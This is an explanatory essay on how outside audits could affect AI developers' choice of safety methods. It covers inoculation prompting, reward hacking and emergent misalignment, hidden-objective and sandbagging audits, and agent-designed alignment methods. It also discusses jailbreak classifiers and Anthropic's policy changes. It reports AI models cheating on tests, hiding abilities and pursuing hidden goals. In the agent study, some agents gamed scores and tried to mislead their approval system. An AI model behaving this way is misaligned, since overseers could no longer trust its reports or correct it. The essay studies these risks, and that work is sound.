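The company could instead name its test before anyone sees the results and give the auditor every result, including those from tests it abandoned. This adds little burden unless the company was planning to report only the most flattering result. To replace the old test permanently, the team could agree with the auditor in advance on a comparison of the kind the EU Code seems to invite. Drug companies can similarly discuss a new technology with the FDA before applying for approval. The auditor would choose the 50 planted faults, so that the team couldn't pick ones its new test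 was sure to find.

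## Which alignment and assessment methods are hardest to defend

Counting planted faults works well when a new test does the same job as the old one, but some newer methods would be hard to defend even with a good score. A method is hard to defend if it looks wrong to an outsider, has no agreed pass mark, produces results that only an expert can interpret, or has no record of use.

Refusal rates have almost none of these problems. If a model declines 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, its refusal rate is 98%. A reviewer can read the requests and answers, and the company can promise in advance to stay above 95%. Counts of red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave, are nearly as simple. But neither number is much evidence of how the model will respond to prompts nobody tried, and 5,000 attacks may all be versions of the same trick.

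These ratings are rough:

| Method | Looks wrong to an outsider | Pass mark | Expert interpretation | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | No | Easy to set | Rarely needed | Long |
| Counts of red-team tests | No | Easy to set | Sometimes needed | Long |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | None agreed | Sometimes needed | Short |
| Tests of a model's internals | No | None agreed | Almost always needed | Short |
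| Training methods found by AI agents | To some people | Public benchmarks | Often needed | Very short |

A method becomes easier to defend when developers and auditors agree on a pass mark, the audit firm hires an expert, or the method builds up a record of use. Looking wrong is a harder problem to fix, because a method can work well and still embarrass the company that used it. Opinions do change, though. Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training once seemed counterintuitive, and OpenAI now says this is its practice.

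### Giving a model permission to cheat

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A model that earns the score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run, is reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) explains that models that learn to cheat like this can also start to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious people or trying to undermine oversight. Researchers call this spread of misconduct emergent misalignment.

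Inoculation prompting tries to prevent the spread by telling the model, during training, that the bad behaviour is allowed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on models that learn by copying example answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take training examples that teach something useful along with something bad. In one experiment, these were Python problems whose solutions simply returned the value that a visible test expected.
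2. Write several instructions that ask for the bad behaviour, and find out which one produces it most often before training.
3. Add that instruction to every training prompt, but leave the answers unchanged. One instruction was that the code "should only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs".
4. Train the model, then remove the instruction before anyone uses it.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They think the method works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

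Training of this kind reduces an error of roughly −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. If a model would answer a maths question in Spanish 1% of the time, the error from the choice of language is 4.6. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 90%, the error falls to 0.1, and training has little left to correct.

Tan and colleagues used the same idea against emergent misalignment. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data, including one of insecure code. The trained models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, but they were much less likely to misbehave in general than models trained without the instruction.

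### How well inoculation works

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on cheating in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery of users who get their sums wrong, and abusive replies on Reddit. A well-chosen instruction reduced the bad behaviour in all four cases, mostly without harming useful skills. With two of the four instructions in the coding experiment, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example contained cheating.

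The wording of the instruction matters a lot. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Step two helps identify good instructions, but not reliably. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour beforehand and how well it worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, and the approach failed for one model that didn't follow instructions in the first place. As a side effect, two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

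Those experiments did not use reinforcement learning, where developers worry most about reward hacking. Jose and Stastny used it to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned. Models that had permission also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

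This is decent evidence that inoculation can limit the spread of bad behaviour, especially since two groups came up with the idea independently. But it doesn't justify assuming that a given instruction will work on a new frontier model.

### When the bad behaviour comes back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training instruction, which gives a reviewer an even better reason to hesitate.

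In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as the training data. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent. When it was present, the rate was close to 100%, much worse than without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90% in different models, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the behaviour.

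In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, which is closer to how developers train models. The answers were obvious lies in response to trivia questions. When the prompt included the exact training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, versus 21.6% for a version that learned from another model's answers. When the prompt instead asked for right answers, the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. Inoculation may therefore be safer in realistic training than the Hitler experiment suggests, although Dubiński and colleagues found that not every model benefited from learning from its own answers.

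A related technique has a similar weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes marking bad behaviour with an invented word during training. The trained model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 with an ordinary prompt to 0.51 with one that mentioned quarantine. Prompts that said the marked situation did not apply often triggered the bad behaviour too.

Such a weakness could matter at scale even if triggers are rare. If a model has 10 million conversations a day, one in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the model misbehaves in 12% of those, it would misbehave in 1,200 conversations a day. A test without triggers would detect none of this misbehavior.

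Bad behaviour can also come back after conventional remedies. Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, which seems much more respectable than inoculation. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples afterwards worked better, but the model still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time with that prompt. An auditor who objects to inoculation because bad behaviour might come back should therefore ask for the same evidence from a company that mixes in good data or retrains on it.

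### How the training logs would look

Penalising a model when it cheats is the more conventional approach. To an auditor who knew nothing else, a company would look strict if its log showed 50,000 cases of catching its model cheating and lowering its score, but reckless if an inoculation log showed 50,000 cases of telling the model to cheat. If the model later did something terrible, a lawyer could persuade a jury with little more than a few entries from the inoculation log.

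The penalty log could be misleading, because it lists only the cheating the company detected. Suppose a model scores 1 when it passes the tests, 0 when it fails and −1 when the company catches it cheating. If the company catches 30% of cheating, a model that always cheats will score 0.4 on average (0.7 − 0.3). If the model can solve only 30% of the problems honestly, honesty earns 0.3, so training will favour cheating despite thousands of penalties. The company would have to catch more than 35% of cheating for training to favour honesty.

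A small amount of undetected cheating in training data can have large effects. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and a file of tests that the models could alter. They first trained several models on about 15,600 example solutions, filtered to keep only those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had cheated to pass. After reinforcement learning, one model trained on these solutions cheated on 96% of puzzles, but the same model did not learn to cheat without them.

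A reviewer who prefers penalties could still be right. Khalifa and colleagues examined the trade-offs between penalties, inoculation and other ways to reduce cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties and inoculation in a coding task and in medical conversations, where the model earned part of its reward for flattery. The best interventions performed about as well as training in which the model could not cheat. Neither study used a frontier model, so neither can show that inoculation would be better for a frontier developer.

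Repairing the tests so that cheating fails is easier to defend than either method, and it also reduced misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiments. However, the developer must first find every loophole. Inoculation doesn't require this, but the developer still has to know what kind of bad behaviour to describe.

There is no good evidence yet that audits have discouraged inoculation. Anthropic has used it in production training, according to Dubiński and colleagues, so how it looks did not deter at least one developer. But Anthropic had few outside reviewers, and a company's lawyers may become more cautious once auditors can ask for training records.

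Hiding or shortening these logs would be a loss, because they list the prompts most likely to bring the bad behaviour back. An auditor could use the log to test the model with the original instruction, some close variations and a few instructions that mean the opposite. If she and the company agreed beforehand on an acceptable rate of misconduct for each group, inoculation would have a pass mark. The method would still look odd, but the auditor could judge it by the test results as well as the wording.

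### Looking inside the model

A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it answers. Researchers can search these numbers for patterns that accompany deception, a hidden goal or another problem. This could reveal a danger that the model's answers don't, but a reviewer can't understand the numbers just by reading them, as she can with a refusal.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests a way to predict which harmless-looking prompts will make an inoculated model misbehave. It compares the model's internal state just before answering with its state in the inoculated training context. Prompts that produced closer states tended to bring the unwanted behaviour back more strongly, and this similarity was a better predictor than whether the prompts resembled the training instruction in wording or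 meaning. Developers could use the similarity score to choose prompts for an ordinary test, which may be easier to defend to an auditor than the score itself. But the research covers only two behaviours in one family of models and has not shown that the similar state causes the misbehaviour.

It is hard to set a pass mark for even an accurate detector. Suppose a program examines a model's internals and flags 90% of deceptive answers and 2% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 answers it will flag 90 deceptive ones and 1,998 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged answers will be deceptive. An expert might consider this very useful, because it narrows the search from 100,000 answers to about 2,100. But a reviewer who expects a safe model to produce no warnings would see a serious failure. If the company raised the threshold for flagging an answer to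 make the report look cleaner, it would miss more deception.

Blind exercises are a more intuitive way to judge these methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of pleasing the automated scorers used in training, even when this didn't help users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model like an ordinary user, did not.

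Refusal rates would probably not have exposed this objective, because a model can decline every harmful request and still try to please its scorers. The exercise is therefore good evidence that investigators need more than a standard set of harmful requests. It is weaker evidence for examining the model's internals in particular, because the successful teams also had the training data. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

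In another blind exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, investigators tried to identify which of five models were deliberately hiding some of their abilities. They used several approaches, including analysis of the models' internals, but could not reliably tell the models hiding abilities from ordinary ones.

Another part of Jose and Stastny's research shows that tests of behaviour can also give false reassurance. They wanted to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning, so they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking when the researchers asked, kept doing so when they argued with it, and approved of its own attempts to cheat. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that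 had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

This is a good reason not to rely on a model's answers, but it gives only limited support for relying on its internals. Jose and Stastny cite earlier research in which beliefs implanted this way often had internal representations similar to those of real knowledge, so an internal test might have been misleading too. Training the model further and seeing how it changed exposed the problem. A safety case that depends on what a model believes could include the same check, although it would take far more resources than asking the model questions.

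For now, internal tests are probably best used to decide what to investigate. If a suspicious pattern leads the team to a prompt that makes the model lie, the auditor can read the false answer herself. If the team finds nothing, she should be cautious about treating this as proof that the model is safe. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm, which would help because somebody has to be able to question how the team interpreted the numbers.

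### Training methods found by AI agents

AI agents can now search for alignment methods themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early example, an agent that reduced problems such as flattery and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study covering ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts.

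For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received scores on several public benchmarks. It could then see what the other agents had tried and propose something better. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

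(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for doing poorly on even one benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

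For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. These gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the methods helped with almost every problem. This is fairly strong evidence that the agents improved the models' behaviour, not just their scores on particular tests.

The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems people worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the people had at most eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150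 attempts.

Picking the best of many attempts makes a method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. An error of that size would not explain the gap for deception, but learning from 150 results might. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as direct.

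A more relevant comparison is with the alignment training a company already uses. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated test of the ten problems, while the released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The agent's result is impressive for so little time and data, but the established training still did better, even though the agent chose solutions by their scores on the same test. A reviewer would be right to ask for more evidence before a company replaced its established training with the agent's solution.

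Some reviewers may be uneasy simply because an AI system designed the training for another AI system. But these methods have better records than many human-designed ones. Each agent had to describe its method, data and reasons before training began, and nobody could edit the description after seeing the result. A second AI system compared the description with the code and rejected methods that didn't match. An auditor could use these records to follow what the agents did without rerunning the 1,601 experiments.

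The records also show why someone should check, since the researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the system that approved their proposals. No cheating was detected in the winning methods. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and was part of the system that checked for cheating, so the system may have missed tricks that the model considered reasonable.

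Honest agents can also be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The danger is greatest for questions with no clear test, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has foreseen. Chen and colleagues studied problems that already had benchmarks, and say that their results may not apply to research that is harder to check. Anthropic's version of their paper has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out "well-characterized", so an auditor who read only that title could easily expect too much.

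For this reason, methods found by agents may be too easy to defend. They have tidy descriptions and high scores on benchmarks that reviewers recognise, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. If an auditor's form contains only one test, a company could spend a few hundred dollars on agents to find a method that passes it, without making the model safer in any other respect.

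## What AI developers have done under scrutiny so far

There is no well-documented public case of a frontier AI developer choosing a safety method because an outside reviewer would accept it, while believing another method was better. This is only weak evidence that such choices are rare. Few developers have faced an audit, and an engineer who made such a choice would have good reason not to write it down.

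Most of the evidence that comes close to showing developers choosing defensible methods over effective ones concerns Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that no other frontier company explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with its models. Anthropic may therefore appear so often in this evidence because it publishes more than other companies, rather than because it behaves more defensively.

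### Breaking a rule to run a better test

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A year later it reviewed its own compliance and listed several shortfalls. In two of them, following the policy exactly would probably have made testing worse.

Anthropic's policy required new evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late because its teams were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. The policy also named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it thought gave a stronger assessment, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

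Anthropic used the method it preferred and accepted a mark against its compliance, which is the opposite of a defensive decision. But the mark did it little harm, because Anthropic was its own reviewer and admitting to breaking a rule by being too thorough is flattering. The other shortfalls were less flattering. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

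In response, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and clarified the rule on changing tests. A company that made the same switch in Illinois in 2028 without amending its framework could face a civil penalty, so its lawyers might not let its engineers treat the change so casually.

### An insider's account

The fullest account from inside a developer is an essay that Holden Karnofsky published in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy. Karnofsky joined the company full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He gave his own views, but he was also defending his project and his employer. The pressure he describes came from Anthropic's public commitments, not from an outside audit.

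Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It set a standard of protection for each level of dangerous capability. One of these, the ASL-3 security standard, was meant to make it hard to steal a model's weights, the large files of numbers that make it work.

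Karnofsky says the standard led staff to focus on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. If the limit were one megabyte per second and the model's weights took up a terabyte, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

He thinks the limits were a pretty good bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. A speed limit is easier to describe in a public document than a hundred small fixes, so a defensible measure may have taken effort away from more effective ones.

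This still isn't a clear defensive decision, because Karnofsky doesn't report that anyone preferred the small fixes at the time but chose the speed limits to protect themselves. He had encouraged the focus on model weights himself, and he changed his mind partly because he learned how hard it is to protect them from the strongest attackers.

The old policy also required Anthropic to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds. As a result, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The same pressure could affect the choice of method, because a team that needs a particular answer has a reason to prefer the test most likely to give it.

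### A commitment that produced a new defence

Karnofsky's essay also contains the best evidence that public commitments can lead to new methods. The old policy required Anthropic to make its models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised a defence called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of this requirement. He believes Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to jailbreak without this policy or one very like it.

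*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the defence works:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It might allow questions about how vaccines work but block instructions for growing a dangerous virus.
2. A language model uses the list to generate a large number of example prompts and answers, and the researchers add variations that resemble real attacks.
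3. The researchers train two classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories, on these examples and a large collection of harmless text.
4. One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer while the model is writing it, and can stop it partway through.

If a new threat appears, the company can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

The main danger is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions. The published results cover three versions of the defence:

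| Version | Resistance to attack | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks by people | Refused too many harmless requests to be practical |
| Improved version, 2025 | Refused over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7% |
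| Successor, 2026 | Strong protection in more than 1,700 hours of attacks | Refused 0.05% of real traffic |

The most impressive early result came from a version of the defence that was too strict to use. The defence made attacks much harder, but when Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version in February 2025, someone found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that fixes a weakness in the original output classifier, which saw the answer without the rest of the conversation. An attacker could therefore hide a dangerous answer by asking the model to use code words. The successor reads the conversation and the answer together.

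It also saves money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs 1 unit, the expensive one costs 50, and the cheap one flags 2% of conversations, the average cost is 2 units per conversation instead of 50.

Some of the successor's checks look for patterns in the model's internal representations. An auditor might struggle to interpret these patterns, but she can still test the whole system by counting how often her attacks succeed and how many harmless requests it refuses.

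The policy produced a new method here but may have distorted priorities in security. Karnofsky's explanation is that the jailbreak goal was ambitious but achievable, while he saw no plausible way to meet the policy's higher security standards in time without something like a long pause, so those standards gave staff little useful direction. Another possible reason is that researchers could measure resistance to jailbreaks directly and were free to choose how to improve it. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result justified the effort, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

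Constitutional Classifiers have since become a benchmark. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the initial version. This promise works much like an equivalence clause, because Anthropic can switch to better classifiers without breaking it.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and downgraded its February assessment of the risk.

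A routine compliance check could have caught this. An auditor would only have needed a list of every place people could use the model and evidence that the classifiers were on in each one.

Coverage can also matter more than quality. Suppose classifiers check 90% of dangerous requests and stop 95% of those they check, or 85.5% overall. Improving them to stop 99% of the requests they check would raise the total to 89.1%, while extending the existing classifiers to all requests would raise it to 95%. The real gap was probably less dangerous than these invented figures suggest, since contractors are presumably less likely than anonymous users to want a biological weapon. Still, some work that earns credit in an audit, such as closing gaps in coverage, is worth doing.

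### Flexibility and the loss of constraints

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company promises to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding protections into the second group. It also drops the implied promise to pause. Instead, it requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company can change.

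Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments can bind a company to measures that turn out to harm safety, and can tempt staff to satisfy the wording of a rule instead of its purpose. He also expects Risk Reports to be more honest, because admitting a risk no longer triggers a drastic self-imposed penalty.

His critics reply that flexibility also removes the constraints that made the policy worth having. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and now offers only statements of intent. He still thinks it was better to announce the change than to break the promises quietly later. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thinks the company should be held accountable for its broken promises. Mowshowitz writes in a second article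 that a policy the company can change at any time depends mainly on trust.

Earlier changes support some of this distrust. In May 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it amended the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks that protection would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but weakening a standard just before meeting it looks bad even when the original was too strict.

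Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not adopt similar protections. They welcome the new reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses internally, but warn that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework".

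They also like Anthropic's new commitment to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly more effective and no more expensive. This resembles a standard based on industry custom, but one that can only strengthen Anthropic's protections. However, Anthropic has to decide for itself when a competitor's safeguard is better.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of flexibility as one. A company that stops promising to use a particular test can switch to a better one, but it gains no such benefit from dropping a promise to pause when its protections are inadequate. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause while remaining free to choose any test.

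Karnofsky would answer that the threat of a pause distorted the company's risk assessments. That is a serious problem, but Anthropic could also have reduced it by letting outsiders make the assessments. Anthropic says that no established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create such organisations.

### What later reports and reviews record

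The Roadmap has already led to a case close to the opening example, in which a new automated test competes with an established one. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it set a goal of building an internal method by January 2027 that is at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty participants combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

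In October, Anthropic finished comparing an automated system with the best human bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the comparison before it had the results. But it built both the classifiers and the system that attacked them, and it judged the outcome. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tests. Anthropic plans to publish more detail, which should help outsiders check whether the attack system was fitted too closely to those questions. Even if it wasn't, people may find jailbreaks the system misses, which would be a reason to keep some bounties.

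A different problem is that models have outgrown established tests of dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. By August, models scored so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that a higher score would reveal little, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

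Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is probably less reassuring than what a company that cared only about defensibility would have written. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, some of them hedged. One is only that Anthropic's training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden and pervasive problem. Anthropic also raised its rating for this kind of risk from very low to low, and it included its own AI model Claude's review of the assessment, a decision some outsiders would find absurd. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote in a review of the August report that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

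This fits Karnofsky's prediction that lower stakes would make the reports more honest. But it is only one company's experience over six months, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company left out.

METR's reviews are the closest thing to an outside audit in this record. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version. METR was more critical in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

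METR was judging an argument, not checking whether Anthropic had completed a list of steps. A developer with this kind of reviewer gains less from choosing a familiar test, because the reviewer will ask what the result proves. The reviews evidently affected what Anthropic wrote, but it is harder to tell whether they affected which tests it ran.

Anthropic's rules make an outside review of its procedures more certain than an outside review of its reasoning. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year that will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It must get an outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning only if the models are extremely capable and the report's public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

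The incidents of summer 2026 have not settled the question either. METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but studying what the agents did is unlikely to reveal which safety tests the engineers had privately preferred. Anthropic's August report covers February to July, which is too early to show much of the response. The company has since added Roadmap goals for the security of its data centres and computing platforms, but it attributes these to its data centre expansion, not to the incidents.

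### New York City's bias audits

The closest existing example of a legally required AI audit is in hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

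The law's rules require auditors to calculate a tool's impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The rules don't require the calculation for age or disability, and they don't set a minimum ratio for passing.

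An impact ratio can reveal an important problem, but it doesn't measure whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. A tool that picked candidates at random from a large pool would score close to 1 for every group. To learn whether a tool is both fair and useful, an employer would have to measure more than the law requires.

It is unclear how many companies ran better tests than the law requires, because employers have to publish only the required summary and a company could keep other results private. Even the required audits are hard to find. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Many of the employers without reports may not be breaking the law, because they have a lot of discretion in deciding whether it covers their tools.

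Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. These studies provide more evidence of employers staying outside the audit than of employers replacing good tests with the impact ratio. The city could learn more about whether employers replace good tests by requiring each summary to list every other test the employer or auditor ran on the tool.
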